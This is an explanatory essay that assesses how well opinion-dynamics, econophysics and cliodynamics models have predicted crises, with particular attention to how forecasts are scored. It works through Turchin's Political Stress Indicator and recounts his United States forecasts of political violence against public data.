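# How well physics-inspired models of society have predicted crises

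## Three families of models and how a crisis forecast is scored

Physics-inspired models of society are mathematical models that treat a public, a market or a state as a large system of interacting parts. The modeller writes simple rules for the parts and works out how the whole behaves, much as physicists do for magnets and ecologists for animal populations. Since the 1970s this work has grown into three families: opinion dynamics, econophysics and cliodynamics. Some modellers in each family have publicly predicted events, including election upsets, stock-market crashes and waves of political violence. Their apparent success depends on how the forecasts are scored as well as on the models, because rare events can make forecasters look better or worse than they are.

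### What each family borrows

Opinion dynamics covers models in which simulated people change their views by simple rules when they meet. Its main borrowing from physics is the Ising model of a magnet. As Brazil (2020) explains in *The physics of public opinion*, each particle on a grid points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat keeps knocking particles out of line. Below a critical temperature, the tendency to line up prevails. If up and down stand for yes and no, the same model can describe an electorate. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) credits the first opinion model by a physicist to Weidlich, in 1971. Galam, Gefen and Shapir (1982), in *Sociophysics*, then used the magnet model to describe a strike. In their factory, dissatisfaction rises when workers in contact with each other behave differently, and the workforce settles where dissatisfaction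 is lowest. If workers influence one another strongly enough, the factory can keep running even when a strike would be the more stable state, and a small group calling for a strike can then bring everyone out. Getting them back costs more than the raise that would have kept them at work. Opinion dynamics models are meant to foresee crises of this kind, in which a workforce or an electorate suddenly switches together. But according to *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of Galam's models, nobody had yet drawn a precise prediction from the strike model, and Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, still find data on opinions scarce compared with the number of models.

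Econophysics applies methods from statistical physics to markets and economies. It borrows the mathematics of physics, but *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007) makes clear that it does not apply Newton's laws or quantum mechanics to people. The physicist H. Eugene Stanley coined the word at a conference in Kolkata in 1995, according to *Development of Econophysics* (2021). The central idea dates from 1963, when the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot argued that price changes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but far more common than a bell curve implies. Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, dates the physicists' arrival in economics to a meeting in Santa Fe in September 1987, a month before that year's stock-market crash. Researchers in this family hope to foresee crashes, and they think markets themselves produce many of them. Bouchaud (2026),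 in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, points out that a large share of big price moves have no identifiable public news behind them, and looks instead to debt, herding and thin trading, which can amplify a small disturbance into a large one. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) compares a market before a crash to a ruler held upright on a fingertip, which any small disturbance will topple, so the particular trigger hardly matters.

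Cliodynamics is the study of history with mathematical models tested against historical data. Peter Turchin coined the name, which, *Cliodynamics* explains, joins Clio, the muse of history, to the study of change over time. Turchin trained as a zoologist, and *Fireside Friday* (2021), a sceptical post on a history blog, traces the approach to his population models of the Mexican bean beetle. *Toward Cliodynamics* (Turchin, 2011) recounts that in 1924 the ecologist Charles Elton attributed the regular swings in lemming and hare numbers to climate, and that two years later the mathematician Vito Volterra showed that predators and prey can produce such cycles by themselves. Turchin looks for similar feedback in states. Structural-demographic theory, the field's main theory, holds that unrest grows when living standards fall, elites multiply and compete, and the state weakens. The theory is about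 long waves of riots, rebellions and civil wars. Across seven cycles of population growth and decline, from republican Rome to Muscovy, Turchin counted on average 0.6 outbreaks of instability per decade while population grew and 3.8 while it fell.

All three families are better at identifying vulnerable systems than at predicting what will trigger a crisis. The strike model can show that a factory is ripe for a walkout, but not who will call it. Turchin makes the same reservation about unrest. The Week's *Cliodynamics* quotes him as saying that the theory "does not predict when and how actual violence will break out", only the conditions that make it likely. That is a reasonable position, but it makes forecasts hard to score, because the absence of a crisis so far neither confirms nor refutes the claim that a system is vulnerable.

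### Four things that pass for prediction

Modellers use the word "prediction" for several kinds of result, which differ in how easily knowledge of the outcome could have influenced the model.

The least demanding test is a fit, in which the modeller adjusts a model's parameters until its curve passes close to existing data. Turchin did this for conversion to Islam in medieval Iran and Spain. He compared three theories, each of which implied a differently shaped curve, and only the one in which each conversion makes others more likely matched the record. Ruling out the other two gives the result some weight. But a flexible model will fit almost any history, so a close fit may mean only that the modeller found settings that reproduce known events.

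A retrodiction tests a model on past events that its authors did not use to build it. The sociologist Rodney Stark guessed that the Roman Empire had about a thousand Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. Several years later, a colleague pointed him to the historian Roger Bagnall's reconstruction, from papyri, of Christianity's growth in Egypt. Turchin calls the comparison between Stark's estimate and Bagnall's reconstruction a true out-of-sample test, meaning one on data not used to build or fit the model. Turchin then compared a curve fitted to the Egyptian data from before 300 with a list of pagan and Christian office-holders between 324 and 455. The curve accounted for 57% of the variation.

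Retrodiction is a stronger test than fitting because the modeller can no longer adjust the free parameters to match the outcome. The modeller still picks the test cases, though, and often knows how they ended. *Predictability of catastrophic events* claims that signs in earlier prices "predict", out of sample, the dates of the crashes of 1929 and 1987. This is at best retrodiction, because both dates were common knowledge. For 1987 it is closer to a fit, because Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud had already searched the prices around that crash for such signs in *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*.

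In a hold-out test, the modeller sets part of the data aside before fitting and then scores the model on all of that part, which removes the freedom to choose flattering cases. Turchin fitted a curve to the growth of the Mormon Church up to the Second World War and found that it tracked post-war membership very well. (The ranking is a rule of thumb. Turchin can hardly have been unaware that the Mormon Church kept growing, whereas Stark had not seen the Egyptian data, so in that respect the retrodiction was the cleaner test.)

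Hold-out tests fail in two common ways. One is leakage, in which information from the test data slips into the fitting. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) reports leakage in four papers on predicting civil wars, all from leading political science journals. In its reanalysis, complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method, although researchers in the field had believed that machine learning far outperformed older statistical methods. The other is reuse of the test data. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, warn that researchers often try many models on the same held-out data and report the best one, which can grossly inflate its apparent accuracy. They recommend using a test set only once.

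A dated forecast, which its author publishes or seals before anyone knows the outcome, closes these gaps because there is no known outcome to influence the method. Philosophers still argue over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to accommodate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) surveys the dispute. Dated forecasts are useful whichever side is right, because people who know the answer adjust their methods, sometimes without noticing. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)*, written from inside the crash-forecasting programme, likewise argues that researchers keep tweaking their procedures, so the events they "predict" become moving targets.

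Turchin argues that a science should not be judged by its forecasts. Nobody can forecast the weather more than seven to ten days ahead, Turchin notes, yet the physics behind it is sound, and geology and evolutionary biology rely on retrodiction. This seems a sound defence of cliodynamics as a way of explaining the past. But a model can warn of a crisis only if it can forecast one, so on that test a true theory that cannot forecast scores the same as a false one.

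### What a forecast has to state

A testable forecast specifies an event, a place, a deadline, a probability, and the measure that will settle whether the event happened. "The country is heading for turmoil" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "There is a 15% chance that an armed rebellion will kill at least 1,000 people in this country before the end of 2030, by the count of this database." Two people who disagree about politics could still agree on whether that happened.

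Forecasters seldom define their terms precisely enough to be scored without interpretation. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked predictions of ten years or more from government, industry and research reports for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research. Of the 435 forecasts that the team could verify, 41% first needed moderate or heavy interpretation. Some referred to the "lower middle class" without giving an income, or to developing countries without listing them. Mullins also had to decide what counted as on time, and allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's span, so a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 was on time if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The margin is defensible, but the forecasters did not set it, and choices made after the event can affect the score.

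Probabilities matter because "may" and "could" are compatible with every outcome. Deadlines also matter, because crises happen often enough that a forecast without a deadline will probably come true eventually, even if the model has no predictive skill.

### Base rates, false alarms and the Brier score

The base rate of a crisis is how often events of its kind happen in an ordinary period. Suppose crises begin in 2% of months, each month independent of the last. Then the chance of at least one is about 22% within a year and about 91% within ten years. A forecast of a crisis "within the decade" would therefore usually be right even if it were made without a model.

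Now suppose that a model sounds an alarm in 80% of the months in which a crisis begins and in 10% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, there will be 20 crises and 980 quiet months. The model will sound an alarm for 16 of the crises and give 98 false alarms, which are warnings that no crisis follows within the stated time. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, will be correct, because quiet months are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many more false alarms than correct ones.

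The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 2% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5%. Whether 14% justifies action depends on the downsides of acting. Moving some savings into cash on a one-in-seven chance of a crash may be sensible, but declaring a state of emergency on the same odds of a riot would be much harder to defend.

To show skill, a model must beat a baseline, which is a simple rival forecast such as "no change" or the historical average. Baselines can be surprisingly accurate. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, so always guessing that location would be right 70% of the time. In the crisis example, a forecaster who says "no crisis" every month is right in 98% of months, while the alarm, read as a plain yes or no,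 is right in just under 90%. This suggests that the share of correct calls is the wrong measure for rare events, because it can rank a forecaster who never gives a warning above one who does.

The Brier score is a better measure. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not. Over the same 1,000 months, five ways of forecasting score as follows.

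| Forecast for each month | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% after an alarm, 0% otherwise | 0.102 |
| Always 0% | 0.0200 |
| Always 2%, the base rate | 0.0196 |
| 14% after an alarm, 0.5% otherwise | 0.0177 |

The same alarm scores far worse than the baseline when its user treats it as certain, but about 10% better when its user converts it into calibrated probabilities. The gaps at the bottom of the table are small, as they always are for rare events, and it takes a long record to distinguish them from luck. A thousand months of data from a single country would take 83 years to collect. Modellers can gather enough data sooner by pooling many countries or markets, but a handful of hits or misses from one country is very weak evidence of whether a model works.

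Researchers also need to choose the score in advance. Hofman and colleagues used one set of Twitter posts and one model of how widely a post would spread, and varied only how they scored the model. A researcher who used a subset of the data and measured how well the model separated successes from failures could have called its predictions extremely accurate, but the model left 60% of the variation across the whole data set unexplained.

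### Counting the misses

People remember the forecasts that came true, but some come true by chance. If 32 people predict five two-way elections by tossing coins, on average one of them gets all five right. Brazil's article credits Galam with foreseeing the French "No" to the European constitution in 2005 and Donald Trump's win in 2016. Turchin's 2010 forecast of upheaval peaking around 2020 also drew notice for coming true. These may be real successes, but judging them requires knowing what else Galam and Turchin forecast.

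A fair record therefore includes every forecast that a person or group made, with the outcomes looked up afterwards. Mullins came close to this by taking as many forecasts as possible from each of 16 documents, whether or not anyone remembered them. Of the 435 forecasts that the team could check, 152 (35%) came true on time. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 of 91 right. The record is still selective and incomplete, because Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour and more than 300 other forecasts could not be verified in the time available.

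In 2009, a group at ETH Zurich began issuing sealed forecasts of market bubbles. It published a digital proof of each document's date and revealed the contents only after the predicted event had passed. This prevents forecasters from rewriting a forecast, but they can still leave out the failures unless outsiders know from the start how many forecasts were sealed.

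## How structural-demographic theory computes political stress

Turchin based his 2010 forecast of upheaval in the United States on structural-demographic theory and its central measure, the Political Stress Indicator. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone devised both to explain why early modern monarchies collapsed, and Turchin later rebuilt the indicator's formula for industrial countries. A few choices about wages and elites largely determine the formula's result.

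### From population growth to revolution

Goldstone wanted a mathematical account of when revolutions happen, and noticed that they come in clusters. Revolts broke out in Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and another cluster began in the late eighteenth. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls finding a common cause by accident. In 1978, after a course in social theory fell through, Goldstone took a job teaching on a course about the American baby boom. One large generation had crowded universities, cities and labour markets and swelled the protests of the 1960s. Longer and faster population growth might have done far more damage to a farming economy that could not expand to match it.

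The theory traces that damage through three parts of society. More people compete for land and work, so rents and prices rise, wages fall and many of the poor move to cities, where revolts are easier to organise. Landowners and employers profit from the cheap labour, so more families become rich enough to seek high office. The number of offices hardly grows, and those left out form rival factions. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. The state must pay for a larger army and administration, but its revenue lags behind prices. When it tries to raise taxes, both rich and poor resist.

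Goldstone searched population histories and found that populations had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. They had hardly grown in two quiet periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760. In a doctoral thesis on England, Goldstone then combined wages, urbanization, age structure, elite competition and royal finances into the first version of the indicator. It was low before the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660, during the civil war and republic, and then fell. Goldstone's 1991 book, *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, extended the argument to France, the Ottoman Empire, China and Japan.

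Goldstone and Turchin both compare revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly along a fault until a small slip releases it. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin 2013) gives the example of the Tunisian fruit vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Such triggers are unpredictable. Goldstone also cites the scholar Timur Kuran's point that people who oppose a regime hide their views until it looks weak, so nobody can tell in advance how many would join a revolt.

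### The formula

Turchin's version of the index multiplies three factors:

Political Stress Indicator = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilization potential stands for the readiness of ordinary people to revolt:

mass mobilization potential = (1/w) × (share of the population in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29)

Here w is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per capita. It can fall even when wages rise, if GDP per capita rises faster. The formula includes young adults because a large cohort has trouble finding work and, in Turchin's view, is especially open to radical ideas.

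Elite mobilization potential stands for competition within the elite:

elite mobilization potential = (1/ε) × (e/s)

In this formula, e is the elite's share of the population, ε is average elite income divided by GDP per capita, and s is the number of government employees per person. The factor grows when average elite income falls relative to GDP per capita, and when more members of the elite compete for each government post.

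State fiscal distress is public debt divided by GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the state. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) measures distrust in the United States by the share of Americans who tell pollsters they trust the government in Washington only some of the time or never. These polls began in 1958, so the full American index also starts in that year.

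Wages and debt appear in official statistics. For the elite, Turchin uses an equation instead of a count. When pay lags behind the economy, employers keep more of what the economy produces, and more commoners grow rich enough to join them. The elite's share of the population therefore changes each year by

de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

where w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as enter it, and μ₀ sets how strongly social mobility responds to wages. In a model of America before the Civil War, Turchin set μ₀ to 0.002 a year and w₀ to 1. With those values, a relative wage stuck at 0.8 would add 0.05% of the population to the elite every year, and an elite of 1% would double in 20 years.

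Elite income follows from whatever the workers do not receive:

ε = (1 − λw)/e

The new symbol, λ, is the share of the population in work, usually about 0.5. Workers receive a fraction λw of output and the elite divides the rest. The equation ignores the state, which Turchin thought reasonable for the nineteenth century, when government took a few percent of American GDP. Turchin wrote that the twentieth century requires a more elaborate approach, but Turchin and Korotayev's model of the modern United States uses the simple equation.

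### A worked example

In an example base year, the relative wage is 1, half the population works, and the elite's share is set to 1 (its true size cancels out when one year is compared with another). Some decades later, the relative wage has fallen to 0.8, the urban share has risen by 5%, and the share of people in their twenties has fallen by 10%. The elite's share and debt relative to GDP have both doubled. Distrust has risen from 60% to 80%, and the number of government posts per head is unchanged.

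| Factor | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential | (1/0.8) × 1.05 × 0.90 | 1.18 times |
| Elite mobilization potential | elite income falls from 0.5 to 0.3, elite share doubles: (0.5/0.3) × 2 | 3.33 times |
| State fiscal distress | debt doubles, distrust grows by a third: 2 × (80/60) | 2.67 times |
| Political Stress Indicator | 1.18 × 3.33 × 2.67 | 10.5 times |

The index has grown more than tenfold, although no input has more than doubled. Turchin drops constants from the formula because only changes over time matter, so the index has no natural unit and no level at which a crisis is expected. It can show that pressure is higher than it was in the same country 30 years earlier, but a tenfold rise does not make a revolution ten times as likely. Estimating the probability of a crisis would require a record of how often crises followed a given rise, including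 the times when none did.

The elite accounts for much of the growth. If the formula for elite income is substituted into elite mobilization potential, the result is

elite mobilization potential = e² / (s × (1 − λw))

The index is proportional to the square of the elite's share of the population, because each additional member both lowers the average elite income and competes for office. Doubling that share therefore quadruples the index. If the elite's share had stayed constant in the example, the index would have grown only 2.6 times.

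The fall in wages directly raises the index by only about 4%. It multiplies mass mobilization potential by 1.25, but it also leaves the elite with more to divide, which reduces elite competition by a sixth. Low wages matter mainly because, in the model, they enlarge the elite year after year.

A weakness of the American version is its reliance on one wage series. Turchin and Korotayev compute both the number of elites and their incomes from the relative wage, and use other data only to set the constants. The wage series therefore drives part of the mass factor and all of the elite factor except the number of government posts. If Turchin chose the wrong series or set w₀ slightly too high, the error would accumulate in the elite's share every year and then be squared. Because two of the three factors depend heavily on the same data, a rise in all three should not be counted as three independent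 pieces of evidence.

Counting elites directly can be a useful check on simulating them. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, had enough present-day data to compare the two methods. Neither showed appreciable unrest in Poland today. The simulated version, run on partial historical data, agreed closely with the fall of communism. The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but a country where the simulated elite was growing fast would be a harder test.

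Turchin also modelled what drives American wages, because the stress calculation depends heavily on the relative wage. From 1927 to 2012, growth in GDP per capita alone accounts for 73% of the variation in real wages. Adding the ratio of labour demand to labour supply raises this to 93%, and adding the minimum wage, his stand-in for non-market forces such as unions and social norms, raises it to 98%. On this account, pay stagnated after the 1970s because baby boomers and immigrants enlarged the workforce while employers turned against unions. The explanation is plausible, but the 98% is weaker evidence than it seems, because series that all rise for decades will fit one another well. Turchin also chose the model's five-year delay so that the simulated wages would stop growing when the real ones did.

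The weights of the three factors are another open choice. Turchin (2013), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History*, a draft of a later book, admits that there is "no theoretical or empirical basis" for choosing exponents that give one factor more weight than another. He adds that the choice makes little difference because the factors tend to move together. That tendency also makes it hard to learn from history which factor matters. Ortmans et al. (2017), in *Modelling Social Pressures*, applied Turchin's formula to Britain, and according to Goldstone, their mass mobilization factor alone predicted strikes, protests and riots fairly well. Turchin and Hoyer (2023), in *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, still list the drivers' relative contributions among the things to be learned.

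### What the index omits

Besides triggers, the index leaves out all influences from abroad. Turchin and Korotayev mention neighbours who foment insurrection, jumps in world food prices, and successful revolutions in similar countries. Any of these could cause unrest while the index stayed flat.

The index also leaves out what Turchin calls "fathers-and-sons" cycles. In several countries, political violence seems to rise and fall about every 50 years, on top of the long waves that the theory describes. In the United States it peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and the next peak was due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left the cycle out of their assessment partly because the 2010 forecast had not used it, and adding it later would have contaminated the test. They were right to leave it out, but unrest around 2020 would then be consistent with either this cycle or the process that the index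 measures. The evidence for the shorter cycle is weaker. The cycle does not appear in Chinese records, and an American peak expected around 1820 never came, which Turchin attributes to favourable structural conditions at the time.

### The historical cases

Turchin and Korotayev list 19 crises to which researchers have applied the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, along with two broader surveys. They count most of these as successful retrodictions. Six of the 19 analyses come from Goldstone's book and nine from Turchin's books, and Korotayev contributed to two more. Other researchers produced only two, on the late Roman Empire and on Britain in the age of Chartism, and both appeared in *Cliodynamics*, the journal Turchin edits.

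Turchin and Korotayev concede "an element of circularity" in the earliest tests, because the same data had been used to build the theory. This clearly applies to England, where Goldstone developed the index. It applies less to the link between population growth and revolt, because Goldstone says he had the idea before he searched through population histories. The list also supports the theory more than the formula. Goldstone says the index identified the timing of the English and French revolutions and of the upheavals of 1830 and 1848, but for China, the Ottoman Empire and Japan he says only that the theory explains what happened.

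The American Civil War shows how much freedom a modeller has even in a later case. Turchin simulated four Northeastern states, on the grounds that the main pressures arose in the North and that the South played a more defensive role. He held the state factor constant because there was no fiscal crisis, so one of the theory's three causes was absent from its main American case. The resulting index falls to a minimum in 1830, starts to climb after 1840 and rises sharply in the 1850s, just before the war. The match is striking, but some of the settings came from the period that the model was meant to explain, or from later. Turchin capped the rural population at 3.5 million because it levelled off there in the second half of the century. He also made the demand for labour grow slowly enough for relative wages to fall, since he already knew that they had fallen. By the standards set out earlier,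 this is closer to a fit than to a retrodiction.

A larger problem is that the list contains only crises. Goldstone also looked at quiet periods, and the long cycles Turchin studied include calm phases, so there has been some test of whether low pressure goes with peace. But there has been no systematic search for false alarms, periods when pressure was high and no crisis followed. Without one, we can't tell how often a high reading is followed by a crisis.

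Britain after 1832 looks like a false alarm. Its population was growing faster than that of any other European country, and neither jobs nor elite positions could keep up, yet it escaped the revolutions of 1848. Goldstone first explained this by Britain's head start in industry. Donagh Davis and Kevin Feeney, who wrote the study of Chartism, later argued that mass emigration to the colonies and the United States had relieved the pressure, and Goldstone now agrees. Emigration fits the theory well, since it removes both surplus workers and frustrated elites. But researchers added it to the explanation only after the theory had given the wrong answer, and a theory is hard to refute if they add a new factor whenever a predicted crisis doesn't happen. Hoyer et al. (2025) have since examined other societies in which pressure built up but reform averted the worst.

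The best evidence for the theory comes from a case where it differs from a simpler Malthusian account. Western Europe had about a century of further instability after the Black Death of 1347 to 1352, although a Malthusian would expect so many deaths to raise living standards and soon bring peace. Structural-demographic theory can explain the delay, which population alone cannot, because it includes competition among elites. The plague left too many nobles competing for the income of a much smaller peasantry, and it took generations of civil war and downward mobility to reduce their numbers.

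Unfortunately, this test depends on some of the poorest data. A critical essay in the online magazine UnHerd collects the caveats from the chapter on medieval France in *Secular Cycles*, the 2009 book by Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov. Turchin and Nefedov call their data "very crude", say there are no systematic wage figures, and warn that the numbers from two of their regions are not directly comparable. They still conclude with some confidence that a fall in the number of nobles helped to end the instability. The essay calls the data plausible but by no means certain, which seems fair. The theory's account of the aftermath of the plague may well be right, but the data from medieval France cannot establish it with anything like the precision of the equations.

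Some of the theory's links are better documented. In England from 1200 to 1800, for example, real wages fell when population pressure on the land increased and recovered when it eased. This supports the theory's first step, from population to living standards, but doesn't test the later steps that lead to elite conflict and revolt.

### Turchin and the critics

Historians mostly rejected Goldstone's book, although it won the American Sociological Association's top prize. Lawrence Stone, a leading historian of the English civil war, attacked it in the *New York Review of Books* as wrong-headed and too broad. Stone had earlier argued that a surplus of would-be elites helped cause that war, and Goldstone had drawn on the argument. The quarrel was therefore more about whether one model could cover England, Turkey and China than about the role of elites in England.

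The essay in UnHerd also criticizes what such a model ignores. *Secular Cycles* explains the French Wars of Religion at length without discussing religion, on the assumption that the Reformation would not have caused such strife in a society without underlying pressures. The essay replies, following the historian Natalie Zemon Davis, that pointing to social tensions tells us little about how and why people turned to violence. It adds that the explanations offered for British stability in the 1830s, such as emigration and timely reform, are in most textbooks. An index of pressure could still be useful as a warning system without explaining what people fought about, just as a seismologist can map dangerous faults without knowing which buildings will fall. But if religious division can push a country into civil war at a level of pressure that another country survives, the index will miss crises.

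Lempert (2018), in *Futurology Needs to Focus on Measurable Variables, Causality and Social Structural Models*, criticises cliodynamics from an anthropological perspective. Lempert warns that researchers who measure the same thing under different names will find correlations that predict nothing, and that finding cycles in data does not replace a theory of what causes them. The warning about measurement fits the American index rather well, because the relative wage appears in it so often. Structural-demographic theory does spell out its causal steps, so the warning about cycles does not apply to it.

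Turchin's fullest reply to the charge of picking convenient data came in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed *Secular Cycles* and its American sequel, *Ages of Discord*. The United States has been through only about one and a half of the theory's long cycles, which is very little evidence for a pattern. Alexander also tried other data series, including Treasury bonds and the dollar-pound exchange rate, to see whether Turchin had shown only those that worked. Turchin answers in *Why Theory Is Important* that he did not infer the cycles from American data. He says the predictions were already in a table in *Secular Cycles*, published in 2009, so the American case is an "out of sample prediction". He adds that the theory determines which variables to examine and makes no predictions about Treasury bonds.

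The reply about bonds is convincing. Searching through thousands of series for ones that rise and fall together would be a worse method, and Alexander's own spot checks found Turchin's figures basically accurate. The claim about prediction needs qualifying, because the 2009 book was about agrarian states. Turchin says in his reply that two chapters of *Ages of Discord* extend the theory to industrial societies and refine the predictions for the United States. In the 2013 draft, population growth no longer depresses living standards directly, and the balance between labour supply and demand does so instead. Turchin made these changes knowing when the Civil War and the riots of the 1960s had happened. He had fixed the main links in advance, from cheap labour to a growing elite to conflict, but not the formulas or the measures.

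Turchin expects murder rates to rise with social pressure, but in the 1990s they fell while the pressure grew. He attributes the fall to a quadrupling of the US incarceration rate, and adds that murder is a symptom rather than one of the theory's drivers. He may be right, but symptoms should then count as only weak evidence for the theory, since they can be explained away when they move the wrong way.

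Few historians have joined the argument since. *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026) reviews a different book by Turchin, on the evolution of complex societies, and expressly does not judge its substance. Scheidel, a Stanford historian of the ancient world who is sympathetic to this kind of work, looks instead at who reads it. Among the 20 most recent works to cite *Secular Cycles*, Scheidel found no conventional historical scholarship. In Scheidel's experience, historians tend to dismiss large generalisations by saying that this is not what they do, while Turchin and like-minded researchers publish in science journals and popular books and make little effort to reach historians. Turchin answers the historians' main objection by saying that every society can be unique and still share features with others, which is surely right in principle. But specialists in medieval France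 would need to check whether there really were fewer French nobles after the plague, and by how much, and Scheidel's count gives little sign that they have been checking Turchin's figures.

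## The structural-demographic forecasts for the United States and what happened

Turchin has published two forecasts of unrest in the United States that specify dates. In 2010 he predicted that instability would probably grow over the next decade, and it did. In January 2017 he made the prediction numerical and stated what result would prove his theory wrong. The 2017 forecast is the better test, and Turchin has done worse on it. The number of deadly events was close to his threshold, but the number of deaths was only about a fifth of the threshold for deaths.

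### The 2010 forecast

The first forecast appeared as a letter in *Nature*. Turchin wrote that instability was "likely" to grow over the next decade in western Europe and the United States. The forecast gives the places and the period, but no measure of instability, no size for the increase, and no probability more precise than "likely".

Turchin and Korotayev assessed the forecast ten years later. They calculated the Political Stress Indicator up to 2011 and projected it to 2020, and the projected curve kept rising. But Turchin didn't publish the details of the American model until 2013, and its data extend a year past the 2010 letter, so only the direction of change was on record in 2010.

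They checked what had happened using the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which covers more than 200 countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes of more than 100) up to 2018. They left out revolutions, purges and major government crises, which are too rare in established democracies to show a trend. In the United States, both counts rose about tenfold after 2010. Demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s.

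Turchin deserves credit for predicting a reversal. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence was falling in both the long and the short run, came out the year after the letter. A forecaster who assumed no change or extended the trend would have missed the rise. However, unrest was already so low that predicting more of it over ten years was fairly safe, and a tenfold rise need not involve many events. Turchin and Korotayev point out that peaceful spells of one or two generations are common in history and that all those studied in detail have ended in violence. Someone who knew only that could have made the same forecast without an index.

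The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Turchin and Korotayev chose it when the outcome was already visible, and most of the events they counted were peaceful protests. Eight years earlier, in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, Turchin (2012) had excluded peaceful demonstrations from political instability because he considered them part of the normal functioning of a democracy. By that definition, only the riots count. Riots also rose steeply, so the forecast still holds, but it rests on far fewer events.

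Unrest rose in France, Italy and Spain at the same time as in the United States and Britain, although nobody had built a full structural-demographic model for any of the three. Turchin and Korotayev mention this in the forecast's favour, which is reasonable, since the letter covered western Europe. But the timing raises a different doubt. Unrest had peaked at different times in the five countries before 2010, and then it rose in all of them almost together. If wages, elites and public debt build up pressure at their own pace in each country, we would expect unrest to rise at different times, so a shared cause seems more likely. The financial crisis of 2008 hit all five countries, social media made protests easier to organise, and the Arab Spring gave protesters an example to follow. The index excludes influences from abroad, and Turchin and Korotayev concede that countries in such a connected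 world are not independent cases. Structural pressure may still have left all five vulnerable to the same shock, but the five rises are closer to one successful forecast than to five.

Ortmans et al. built a model of Britain and forecast growing instability there into the 2020s. British riots and demonstrations had last peaked in the early 1980s, and after 2010 they rose much as they did in America. But Ortmans et al. published in 2017, after most of the rise that Turchin and Korotayev measured had happened, so only their predictions for later years count as forecasts.

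The assessment's figures do not include the events of 2020, which many people associate with the 2010 letter. Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020 and discussed the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd in a postscript. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the pandemic from the theory, although they noted that epidemics are more common in periods of crisis. They treated Floyd's death as a trigger and expected more triggers, because none of the underlying pressures had eased.

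### Two thresholds for 2025

Several people had meanwhile challenged Turchin to be more precise. In January 2017 Turchin, in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, took up a suggestion from the economist David Andolfatto and used the database from his 2012 article, which covers deadly political violence in the United States since 1780. Its rules were already in print, so anyone could check the result. The theory implied, Turchin wrote, that violence in the 2020s would be worse than in the peak around 1970 and perhaps as bad as in the one around 1920. He set two thresholds:

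- more than 100 deadly events in five years
- more than 5 deaths per million people in five years

If violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025, he wrote, "then SDT is wrong", SDT being structural-demographic theory.

Few forecasts in this field are as easy to test as Turchin's, because he named the country, the measure, the deadline and the result that would count as failure, omitting only a probability. He said the forecast would not apply if politicians adopted reforms, though he doubted that they would listen before violence reached the predicted level. Asked about his reputation in the comments, he replied that he hoped to be wrong, and that "we learn more by making quantitative falsifiable predictions".

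The database averages only 35 events per five years over its first 230 years, which makes the threshold for events seem more daring than it probably was. The database includes shooting rampages, which had become much more common since the 1980s. A reader commenting under Turchin's post compared the database with the magazine *Mother Jones*'s list of mass shootings, which ran to 2016. If the old ratio between the two still held, Turchin's database would already be recording about 70 rampages every five years, before adding any riots or assassinations. This rough estimate suggests that a "no change" forecast in 2017 should have started from at least 70 events, twice the long-run average.

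Nine years later, in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) reported that the latest five-year period had "just exceeded" 100 events. He called the prediction fulfilled and counted it as further support for the theory. He did not mention the threshold for deaths in the post.

### A recount from the public data

That threshold is easy to check against the public *US Political Violence Database* from Seshat, a historical databank that Turchin helped to found. The database has 97 entries between January 2021 and July 2025, with 349 deaths. The table compares 2020 to 2024, probably the period Turchin meant, with the previous five years. The figures are calculated from the database's entries and do not come from Turchin or Seshat.

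| Period | Entries | Entries with one death | Deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 57 | 4 | 428 | 1.3 |
| 2020–2024 | 101 | 40 | 348 | 1.0 |
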